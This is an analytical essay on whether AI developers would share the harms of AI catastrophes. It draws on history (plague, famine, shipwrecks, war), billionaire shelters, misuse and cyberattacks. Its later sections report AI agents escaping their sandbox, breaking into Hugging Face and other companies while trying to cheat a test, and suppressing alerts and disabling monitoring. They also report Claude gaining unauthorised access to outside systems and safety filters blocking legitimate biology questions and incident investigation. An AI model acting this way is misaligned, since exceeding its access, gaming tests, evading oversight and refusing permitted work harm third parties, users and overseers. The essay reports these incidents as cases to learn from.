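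Counting expected deaths could give the opposite answer. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments that used a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Forecasters in those tournaments put the probability by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. At the top of that range, the expected toll is 2.8 million deaths. An 11 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people has an expected toll of 110,000, and mass unemployment could pass the $100 billion mark without killing anyone. But at the bottom of the range the expected toll is only 80,000, so the answer depends on very small probabilities that nobody knows well.

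If the higher estimates are right, most of the expected deaths come from catastrophes that even developers would struggle to escape. Self-preservation would then give developers a reason to try to prevent the deadliest outcomes, but much less reason to prevent the losses of livelihood and political freedom that make up a large part of what the experts feared.

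## Has wealth protected people in past catastrophes, and could it protect AI insiders?

A shelter or a fortune reduces a developer's exposure only if it works during the catastrophe. There has been no AI catastrophe to study, but historians have compared the death rates of rich and poor people in plagues, famines, shipwrecks and wars. Wealth protected some people almost completely and made no difference to others. In the First World War, members of the British upper class who served died at a higher rate than others who served.

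### Plague

The Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in 1347, is the classic example of a disaster from which wealth did not protect people. It killed roughly 30 to 60 per cent of people in the parts of England it struck, according to *Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London* (Godde, DeWitte and colleagues, 2025). Historians have called it a "universal killer", but *The sex‐selective impact of the Black Death and recurring plagues* (Curtis and Roosen, 2017) contrasts that label with more recent evidence that the plague was selective.

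Great landowners seem to have had some advantage. The historian J. C. Russell used official inquiries into dead landowners' estates to estimate that about 27 per cent of the English Crown's chief tenants died. Bishops' registers suggest that 40 to 45 per cent of parish priests died. Much of the gap may be because priests visited the dying, while great landowners could move between manors.

Later outbreaks often struck the poor harder. In 2016 the economic historians Neil Cummins, Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda used about 930,000 burial records to track plague in London between 1560 and 1665. The four great plagues of that period each raised deaths to five or six times the usual rate, but the toll in the wealthier central parishes fell markedly from one to the next. This may be partly because the very rich left for their country houses, as Mackenbach and Dreier (2012) suggest in *Dances of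 death*, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

That advantage disappeared in seventeenth-century Italy. Curtis and Roosen, drawing on the economic historian Guido Alfani, report that the last great Italian plagues killed rich and poor alike. Those plagues spread widely through the countryside, so a country house offered much less protection. In one town's plague hospital in 1630, rich patients died at a higher rate than poor ones. The rich had more say over whether they went in, which worked against them, while the poor got better conditions there than they would have had outside.

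Wealth protects people much more in some epidemics than in others, depending on the disease. Alfani notes that very deadly epidemics can reduce inequality simply by killing the poor, but only when the disease strikes them selectively. Cholera struck the poor selectively in the nineteenth century.

Tax records from Dijon show what each head of household paid and whether they were alive a year later. Galanaud, Galanaud and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality and demographic recovery in early post-black death epidemics*, linked the city's annual registers to follow individuals through two epidemics. In 1400, 15.1 per cent of the 2,149 people on the register died. Among those already registered the year before, the death rate was 19.3 per cent for people paying the lowest tax and 13.4 per cent for everyone else.

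But low wealth raised the death rate only among recent arrivals. Low taxpayers in their first year on the register were 1.7 times as likely to die as better-off newcomers, while among people registered for ten years the difference had disappeared. Of the richest tenth of taxpayers, 16.1 per cent died, compared with 16.2 per cent of the rest. People in the middle had the lowest death rate, about 13 per cent. The richest group had only 180 people, so their true risk could have been between 11 and 21 per cent, and they could still have had a moderate advantage.

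Having relatives nearby may have helped newcomers more than money did. Among recent arrivals paying the lowest tax, 30.2 per cent of those with no traceable family in Dijon died, compared with 12.5 per cent of those with family. The second figure is based on just 40 people, and newcomers may also have been younger or had less resistance to the disease. In the epidemic of 1438–39, low taxpayers died at about the same rate as everyone else. But the registers leave out most of the very poor, and other records report exceptional mortality among them in 1438.

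Wealth bought much more protection against the ordinary dangers of life. Lahelma (2026), in *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world*, cites figures for early seventeenth-century Geneva, where a girl born into the top class could expect to live 37 years and a boy 35, compared with 21 and 18 in the lowest class. Medieval elites had better food and housing but no effective way to avoid the deadliest epidemics, a pattern historians call the "peerage paradox".

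### Influenza and COVID-19

Edgar Sydenstricker, a statistician at the US Public Health Service, analysed household surveys from several American cities and found that illness and death in the 1918 influenza pandemic were more common among the poor. This pandemic, too, had a reputation for affecting all classes alike. The demographer Svenn-Erik Mamelund later compared a rich and a poor parish in Kristiania, now Oslo. After allowing for age, sex and marital status, he found that people in small flats and people in the poor parish were more likely to die, but that a person's own social class made no further difference. This suggests that crowding mattered more than class.

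The gap between countries was much wider. Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the pandemic killed about 0.2 per cent of people in Denmark and 4.4 per cent in India, and that average income accounted for a large part of such differences.

Isolation could protect people better than money. American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and recorded no deaths from the pandemic. Neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship from New Zealand land infected passengers and lost about a fifth of its people.

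COVID-19 deaths tracked income more clearly. Between March and July 2020, according to the Office for National Statistics, COVID-19 killed about 140 people per 100,000 in the most deprived tenth of areas in England and 63 in the least deprived tenth, after adjusting for age. Death rates are always higher in poor areas, but COVID-19 widened the gap. Programmers could work from home, while bus drivers had to work near strangers. Even the richest areas, though, had nearly half the death rate of the poorest.

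### Famine

Starvation depends on purchasing power much more than disease does. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen studied the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. Bengal had only about 5 per cent less rice that year than its average over the previous five years, and 13 per cent more than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice far faster than rural wages, and farm labourers and fishermen could no longer afford to eat. Many workers in Calcutta got subsidised food through their employers, and the city's own residents largely escaped starvation.

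Most famine victims die of disease, however, and being able to afford food protects people much less against disease than against hunger. Sen found that more than half the deaths in Bengal came after 1943, when the worst of the hunger had passed but malaria and other diseases were spreading among weakened people. In Ireland in the 1840s, typhus and relapsing fever killed far more people than outright starvation. Lice carried both diseases out of crowded workhouses to people who had enough to eat. Dozens of doctors and clergymen who visited the sick died in 1847 alone. Doctors at the time reported that well-off people caught fever less often, but were more likely to die if they caught it.

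Money was therefore enough to protect people in Ireland from hunger, but to be safe from fever they also had to keep away from the sick, as absentee landlords in London could.

### Shipwrecks

The *Titanic* took two hours and forty minutes to sink in 1912. The *Lusitania*, which a German submarine torpedoed in 1915, sank in 18 minutes. The economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared the two sinkings in 2010 because the ships and their passengers were otherwise quite similar, and about a third of the people on board survived in each case.

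The British inquiry found that 62 per cent of first-class passengers on the *Titanic* survived, compared with 41 per cent in second class and 25 per cent in third. First-class passengers had no such advantage on the *Lusitania*, which sank in 18 minutes, and fewer than 40 per cent of passengers survived in every class. Frey and his colleagues think that social rules need time to take hold, and that people on the *Lusitania* had so little time that they just tried to save themselves. First-class passengers on the *Titanic* also had cabins closer to the lifeboats, which helped only because there was time to load them.

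Sex and age affected survival on the *Titanic* as well as class, because the crew put women and children first. Third-class women had a higher survival rate (46 per cent) than first-class men (33 per cent), and second-class men had the lowest of all (8 per cent). Two ships are also a very small sample, and the *Lusitania* tilted so badly that many of its lifeboats were useless to passengers of any class.

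Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson studied 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011 and found that crew members did best, with 61 per cent surviving, compared with 37 per cent of male passengers and 27 per cent of women. Women did no better when a ship sank slowly, which is some evidence against Frey's explanation. The crew's advantage may be a better guide to the prospects of AI insiders than the fate of first-class passengers, because it probably came from knowing the ship and hearing early that it was in trouble.

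### War

In the First World War, high social rank often put people in more danger. Between 15 and 17 per cent of British army officers died, depending on the count, compared with 12 or 13 per cent of other ranks. The historian David Cannadine found that about one in five British and Irish peers and peers' sons who served lost their lives, compared with one in eight of everyone who served. Young officers from expensive schools led attacks on foot, while army doctors rejected many poor men as unfit and the government kept miners and munitions workers at home.

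The pattern changed in later American wars. The political scientists Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen found that richer and poorer American communities lost people at similar rates in the Second World War, but that poorer ones lost more in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. During the Vietnam War, a young man whose family could pay for college could put off the draft. The gap may not have been large. Arnold Barnett, Timothy Stanley and Michael Shore found that about 30 per cent of the American dead in Vietnam came from the poorest third of the country and 26 per cent from the richest.

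Dividing a better-off group's death rate by the overall death rate gives a rough exposure ratio for some of these disasters, counting deaths alone.

| Disaster | Better-off group | Their death rate | Overall death rate | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, England | The Crown's chief tenants | 27% | 30–60% | 0.5–0.9 |
| Plague in Dijon, 1400 | Top tenth of taxpayers | 16.1% | 16.2% | 1.0 |
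| *Titanic*, 1912 | First-class passengers | 38% | 62% of passengers | 0.6 |
| *Lusitania*, 1915 | First-class passengers | 61% | 62% of passengers | 1.0 |
| First World War, Britain | Peers and their sons who served | 20% | 12.5% of those who served | 1.6 |
| COVID-19, England, March–July 2020 | Least deprived tenth of areas | 63 per 100,000 | About 90 per 100,000 | 0.7 |

None of these ratios is close to 0, although a rich landowner's risk of starving in Bengal would have been close to 0. But most of these groups are much larger than the group of AI company founders, and much less rich compared with their neighbours. A merchant in the top tenth of Dijon's taxpayers, for example, had no means of escape comparable to a private jet and a house in another hemisphere.

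### When wealth helps

Whether wealth protects people in a catastrophe depends mostly on whether they have enough warning to use it, have somewhere safe to go, and can keep getting supplies, and on whether anyone is trying to harm them in particular.

People often had warning in plague years, because news of an outbreak could arrive before the disease. Doctors advised those who could afford it to leave early, go far and come back late. Fleeing works badly when a disease spreads before symptoms appear, since people may take it with them.

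AI insiders could have an advantage in a catastrophe because they may learn of a dangerous failure before the public does. Antipov (2026) writes in *Конец света по подписке*, a Russian round-up of reports on billionaires' preparations, that Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The staff who checked the runs knew about these cases before anyone outside the company could read about them. They would not get this early warning if a system concealed what it was doing.

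Someone with a refuge abroad also needs permission to enter the country. New Zealand, a popular refuge among rich Americans, closed its border in March 2020 to almost everyone who wasn't a citizen or resident. Google's Larry Page was allowed in the following January because his child needed medical treatment, and he received residence as an investor soon afterwards. His money plainly helped him get residence, but he still needed a working government to approve it.

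Stockpiles run out, so people in a long catastrophe also need new supplies. During the siege of Leningrad, families traded furs and pianos for bread, while senior Communist Party officials ate well because of their jobs. Position was worth more than property there because officials controlled the deliveries.

The last condition is the hardest for a famous person to meet. The Khmer Rouge regarded city dwellers and educated people as enemies, so advantages that would have helped people in an ordinary famine made them targets. The economist Damien de Walque found that Cambodians with an urban or educated background were more likely to die under the regime.

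A shelter generally needs all four conditions at once. If each has an independent 70 per cent chance of being met, all four will be met only 24 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, a shelter that worked 24 per cent of the time would raise the highest risk a developer would accept from 4.8 to 6 per cent. But a developer who wrongly believed that the shelter would always work would accept a risk of up to 33 per cent.

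### What AI insiders have actually prepared

The best evidence about private shelters comes from planning records. Building documents for Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg's ranch on the Hawaiian island of Kauai show an underground shelter of about 465 square metres, with a heavy metal door filled with concrete. The documents also show a tunnel to the houses and an escape hatch, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese article *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026). Antipov reports that the estate will have its own water, energy and farmland, and room for more than 100 people. He also reports that Zuckerberg has denied building a doomsday bunker and described the underground structures as ordinary utility rooms and a shelter.

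Peter Thiel, a technology investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, failed to get permission for a complex he planned to build in New Zealand. He became a citizen there in 2011 and bought 193 hectares near Wanaka in 2015. The complex would have covered about 18 acres, with accommodation for him and his guests set into the hills, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. In 2022 the authorities rejected his application because of the damage to the landscape.

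Thiel's case also shows how accounts of billionaires' preparations can become exaggerated. *Billionaire apocalypse bunkers & other hideouts*, a post on the personal blog Energy Skeptic, says he has bunkers in New Zealand and Argentina. But the news report it quotes about Argentina describes a mansion in one of the most exclusive parts of Buenos Aires.

In 2016, Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks, and land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to. The dangers he mentioned included an engineered virus and an AI that attacks people. Antipov reports that in October 2026 Altman confirmed he had a ranch that could run without outside utilities and said he had a survivalist outlook, partly because of COVID-19. He denied having a bunker with guns on the walls.

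Other claims come from estimates or second-hand accounts. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman guessed that more than half of the Silicon Valley billionaires he knew had made some preparation of this kind. In October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on discussions at Anthropic about buying land in remote parts of the United States. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026) places these discussions in the company's early days and says no purchase followed. 虎嗅网 reports that some early employees are considering it now. The two accounts contradict each other on the date, and neither is evidence that anyone at Anthropic owns a refuge.

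In November 2026, *Der Spiegel* covered several of these cases in a report on how Silicon Valley's "AI princes" are preparing for disaster. *Spiegel рассказал, как «князья ИИ» готовятся к концу света* (2026), a summary by the Russian business outlet РБК, says Altman is stocking up on weapons, gold and medicine. But Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026) correctly traces the list to the interview he gave ten years earlier. Both accounts are second-hand, and Life.ru is not a strong source. Life.ru also includes Starbase, the Texas town around Elon Musk's rocket site, among unusual survival strategies, but Antipov found no evidence that Musk created the town as a refuge.

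AI companies are preparing too, but for a disaster that they expect to survive. According to Antipov, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have rehearsed their response to a major AI incident, such as a cyberattack that shuts down banks, the internet, power stations and water supplies. Some people in the industry think one could happen within six to twelve months. The companies have discussed how to divide responsibility, deal with Congress and respond to demands that they stop developing their most powerful models. OpenAI stresses that preparing for an emergency doesn't mean that one is inevitable. The plans seem to protect the companies' standing more than anyone's life.

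### Would the shelters work?

A remote ranch with its own food, water and power would be most useful in a disaster that spread slowly, spared remote places and ended within a few months. A pandemic might fit that description if the owner left early enough. Zuckerberg and Thiel would each need a pilot, who would presumably want to bring family. Zuckerberg would have to cross nearly 4,000 kilometres of ocean from California, and Thiel, who once told Altman of a plan to escape to New Zealand by private jet, more than twice that.

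Supplies would last longer at Zuckerberg's ranch than in a basement full of canned food, but solar panels, pumps and medical equipment need spare parts, and a seriously ill owner needs a surgeon. Room for 100 people is therefore a practical advantage, though the owner would also have to feed them and stay on good terms with them.

Shelters are also hard to keep secret, because the planning records that prove they exist show where they are. *Energy Skeptic* mentions friends of the writer who live near one retreat and joke that they know exactly where to go when they get hungry.

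The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thinks an owner's own staff are the bigger danger. In an essay for the German monthly Blätter, he describes meeting a group of very rich men who asked him where and how to build their bunkers. One of them had nearly finished his, according to Rushkoff's book *Survival of the Richest*, and wanted to know how to keep control of his guards after the disaster, when money might be worthless. The men considered locking up the food with codes that only they knew, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, or using robots instead. Rushkoff suggested treating the guards well now. The men were a handful of unnamed investors, not the heads of AI companies, but anyone who needs armed protection has the same problem.

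Wealth did not reliably protect Roman emperors. Joseph Saleh, an engineer who studies how systems fail, counted 69 rulers of the unified empire and found that 62 per cent died violently. Guards killed several, including Caligula and Pertinax. Robot guards might solve this problem if they stayed loyal, but after a loss of control over AI they could be more dangerous than the human guards they replaced.

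In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." According to Fortune (2025), which draws on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, he reasoned that governments around the world would want such a powerful technology and the scientists would need protection. He added that going into the bunker would be optional. His stated concern was other people, though the story is often retold as one about a scientist hiding from his own creation. If he was right, building AGI would put its developers in a danger that the general public didn't share, and their exposure ratio for that danger would be well above 1.

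Owning a shelter doesn't mean that the owner expects to need it. Zuckerberg's whole estate has cost over $300 million, most of it for land and houses. For someone worth roughly $200 billion, that is like a household worth $200,000 spending $300. People who can insure themselves so cheaply may do so even against dangers they think very unlikely.

The shelters also offer little protection from the more ordinary harms of AI. 虎嗅网 contrasts Altman's preparations with his argument in October 2026 that society has to tolerate some bad things, such as hacking, scams and misuse, to get the benefits of AI and keep people free to use it. A ranch at Big Sur would not protect Altman from a scam, but his wealth would, because he could lose more than most people will ever own and still be rich.

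At the other extreme, when a *Wall Street Journal* interviewer asked Altman about a bunker in 2023, he replied that he had some structures but wouldn't call them that, and that none of it would help if AGI went wrong. His exposure to extinction through loss of control is therefore still close to everyone else's. His stores would matter more in a disaster that killed many people but left the roads open long enough for him to reach the airport.

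## Would an AI-enabled pandemic or infrastructure attack harm developers themselves?

*Misuse* means deliberate harm done by people using an AI system, and how much of that harm developers would share depends on the attack. A contagious disease released this way could infect the founders of an AI company however rich they were, but a cyberattack on a hospital usually wouldn't affect them.

| Harm | Developers' share | Main reason |
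|---|---|---|
| Fast, deadly pandemic | Nearly full | It could infect them before they knew to isolate |
| Slower pandemic | Partial | They can work from home until a vaccine arrives |
| Local or non-contagious attack | Hardly any | They would have to be nearby |
| Long failure of power or cloud services | Nearly full | AI companies can't operate without them |
| Ordinary cybercrime | Hardly any | The victims are mostly other organisations and their customers |
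| Break-in at an AI company | Full | The company is the victim |
| Break-in by a company's own AI agents | Partial | The law and lost trust return some of the cost |

The last row isn't strictly misuse, because nobody intends the harm, but it raises the same question of who pays.

### Diseases that spread and diseases that don't

A contagious disease spreads from person to person, so it can reach a developer thousands of kilometres from the original attack, through a colleague or a child's school. A poison, or a germ that doesn't pass between people, harms only people exposed at the source, so a developer's exposure ratio would be close to 0 for most attacks of that kind.

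Developers may escape harm even when they are the targets. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two United States senators. The senators were unharmed, but five people died, including two postal workers. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, and attackers may prefer weapons like this because a contagious disease could kill their own friends and families. If so, the attacks that AI makes more common will mostly be the kind least likely to harm developers.

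A person's risk from a contagious disease depends heavily on how early they can isolate. Suppose a disease kills 2 per cent of the people it infects, and half the public catches it. A developer who works from home might have only a 10 per cent chance of infection. Their chance of dying would then be 0.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the average person, giving an exposure ratio of 0.2. In the earlier example, where a developer stood to gain 1 and an unprotected person to lose 20, this ratio would raise the highest risk the developer would accept from 4.8 to 20 per cent. If early access to a vaccine halved the developer's remaining danger, that limit would rise to 33 per cent.

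But that assumes the developer gets a warning. If half of all infections happened before anyone noticed the outbreak, the developer's own chance of infection would be about 30 per cent. The exposure ratio would be 0.6, and the developer would accept a risk of only 7.7 per cent. A vaccine would probably come too late to help much, since even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed in record time, took about a year.

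A pandemic might harm developers' health more than their finances. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose by more than 40 per cent. Data centres would still need technicians on site and chip factories would still need workers, but investors in AI could come out of a moderate pandemic richer. A much deadlier pandemic would stop the deliveries and medical care that people in isolation rely on, including those in private shelters.

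### Does AI make a biological attack easier?

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment from the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks, and the people judging their results didn't know who had used AI.

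AI made no clear difference to whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined the results in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

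So few people finished that the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rate they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so even those who succeeded were far from making a weapon. The biggest limitation now is the age of the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

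Anthropic's assessments of its 2026 models are less reassuring. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 in its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1's classification, "with some uncertainty". Hong's experiment doesn't contradict the CB-1 judgments, because it tested older models on people with less training.

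Neither threshold depends on whether the weapon is contagious. CB-1 includes known chemical weapons, so a model could reach it by helping with attacks that would almost never harm Anthropic's staff. A company that cared only about its own survival would guard against contagious weapons and neglect the others.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model based on the same technology as Mythos 5, it blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic later explained that it did this because dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. The block must have frustrated many legitimate biologists, but it let the company offer the model for other work without first deciding which biology questions were safe. The decision is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic was protecting itself, its business or strangers.

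### When power, payments or the cloud fail

AI companies depend heavily on systems that a large cyberattack might shut down. Their models run in data centres that use a lot of electricity, often on computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If the grid fails, generators can keep a data centre running until the fuel runs out. If the cloud provider's systems fail, nobody can reach the chips, even if they still work.

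A payments failure would hurt a developer more slowly. Customers could keep using its models, and it could collect most of what they owed once the banks recovered. But it would still have to pay staff and suppliers in the meantime, and a start-up spending more than it earned might run short of cash quite quickly.

A short interruption isn't very expensive for a company that keeps its customers. Losing all sales for ten days costs 2.7 per cent of a year's revenue, so a 3 per cent rise in sales the following year would more than make up for it. If the outage lasted for weeks, customers might go elsewhere while the company still had to pay for idle chips. In a long blackout, the staff would need food, water and medical care like everyone else, and few of them own a property stocked for emergencies.

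In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It was an accident rather than an attack, but it gives some idea of who is harmed when a widely used system breaks. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, with health care and banking losing the most. CrowdStrike's shares fell by more than a third within weeks but had recovered by November.

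### Who pays for ordinary cybercrime?

Most cyberattacks hit a single organisation rather than a power grid, and the losses fall on that organisation and the people who depend on it. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which processes blood tests for several London hospitals. One of those hospitals, King's College Hospital, later found that a long wait for a test result during the disruption had contributed to a patient's death.

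An AI company can afford a large security team. A dental practice or a small charity usually can't.

Developers also have limited power to stop criminals from using AI. A company can close an attacker's account, but nobody can do much about an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

More cyberattacks would also increase demand for defence, which AI companies sell. Anthropic, for example, offers all its Enterprise customers a product called Claude Security, which uses the abilities of Mythos 5.1. These sales could weaken developers' incentive to prevent attacks, even if developers don't want attacks to happen. If extra sales of security products exceed what developers lose to attackers, their exposure ratio for this kind of harm is negative.

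### Attacks on AI companies

An AI company is more exposed to harm when it is the target of an attack. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on an account in *The Washington Post*, reports that the agents reached meeting notes, salaries, job offer details, and staff conversations about advanced AI models.

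Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security faults. According to Anthropic, Cathedral's researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, then got in through commercial software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Anthropic said they reached some business contacts and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the models. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

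The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral called the findings a warning to American business, while Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the threat to national security and breaking the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the newspaper's request. He thought the problem was real and widespread, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. Cathedral had a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger because it sells security tools, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to play it down.

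Anthropic's staff were directly exposed here, since the salaries and conversations were theirs. A thief might have sold that information or used it for blackmail. An AI company that neglects security therefore risks its own secrets, so shared fate should restrain it fairly well.

The shared-fate argument works less well when the stolen data belongs to customers. In November 2025, hackers took information about thousands of OpenAI's users in a breach involving the analytics company Mixpanel. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that the stolen data included names, email addresses and locations. One user sued both companies within weeks. Without such lawsuits, users would bear most of the harm.

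### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website researchers use to share models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. They were running as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and were supposed to stay cut off from the internet, but they escaped. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and that none of their efforts improved their scores.

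Hugging Face had to clean up the damage. It reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had gained access to some internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. Its staff worked round the clock to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and the company brought in outside investigators. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. But it advised users to replace their own access keys as a precaution, which passed some of the work on to people who had nothing to do with OpenAI's test.

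KQED reported that Hugging Face also stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's testing. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own computers. In this case, at least, the demand for AI defence didn't benefit the commercial providers.

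The agents also reached other companies. Modal Labs told reporters that an agent had accessed its systems, according to Fortune (2026). *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found breaches of four services besides Hugging Face by 28 July.

OpenAI suffered some of the damage too. On 4 July, before the Hugging Face attack, heavy activity by agents knocked out one of its internal services. The company blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and they later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal team had noticed some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July failure did not recognise how the agents were working together.

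This closely resembles Rohin Shah's 2019 worry that researchers might patch the symptoms of small failures and redeploy the system. OpenAI's own systems were failing, so it had a selfish reason to find the underlying fault, but it still missed it.

### What did it cost OpenAI?

OpenAI spent 3 million hours of chip time investigating the incident. Experts told Forlini that this was worth between $4 million and $15 million, probably about $7 million, although the company may have taken it from its existing research budget. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July. Delangue chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

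The delay to OpenAI's research probably cost far more than the investigation. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The company said tightening security had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring needed roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

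The break-in doesn't account for all of that. Fortune reported that OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might be dangerous enough at hacking to require a pause under the company's own rules.

Forlini mentions a more personal reason for developers to be careful. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which could bring employees and executives millions or even billions of dollars, and the starting price would depend partly on whether investors trusted the company. Public anger about harm to strangers could therefore cost the people with the most to gain from the sale a lot of money, as long as the public heard about the harm.

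### Can California send the bill back?

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers the community. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

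The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. This is nearly a textbook complaint about an externality. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state counts it among "80 known incidents". Attorney General Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

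OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. It has a point about the other labs, since Anthropic found three similar cases of its own. But that is a better reason to apply the same rules to all of them than to leave the costs with companies like Hugging Face.

Taking away profits would be a weaker remedy than it sounds. The developer in the earlier example gains from a catastrophe and so accepts any risk. If a court took away only that gain, the developer would still lose nothing and would accept any risk short of certainty. In this case there may be little profit to take, because the model that drove most of the attack was only for internal research. An order to change OpenAI's practices would probably do more good, because it would make the company spend money on safety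 before the next accident and wouldn't depend on every victim being willing to sue.

Alabama's attorney general also opened an investigation into OpenAI in August, after the Hugging Face breach (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). In September, a separate lawsuit asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI said the case was without merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

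All of this was possible because OpenAI recognised its own agents' work and admitted it. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later. If a criminal had carried out the same attack with an open model, Hugging Face would have had the same damage to repair, but California might have had nobody to sue.

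## Would mass unemployment caused by AI make its developers richer?

Mass unemployment is the clearest case of an AI catastrophe that could enrich AI developers. Employers who replace workers with AI spend less on wages, and AI companies hope to earn a share of that saving. Whether developers would end up richer depends on how much of the saving they could keep, and on whether they would lose those gains because of poorer customers, taxes or public anger.

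### Where a lost wage goes

Suppose an employer pays $100 in wages for a batch of work, such as answering customers' calls, and an AI system can do the work just as well. The computing costs $20, which goes to cloud providers, power companies and chip makers. Who gets the other $80 depends on who has competitors.

| | AI company has no rivals | AI companies compete, employer has no rivals | AI companies and employers both compete |
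|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the AI service | $90 | $30 | $30 |
| AI company keeps | $70 | $10 | $10 |
| Computing suppliers receive | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Employer keeps | $10 | $70 | $10 |
| Customers save | $0 | $0 | $60 |

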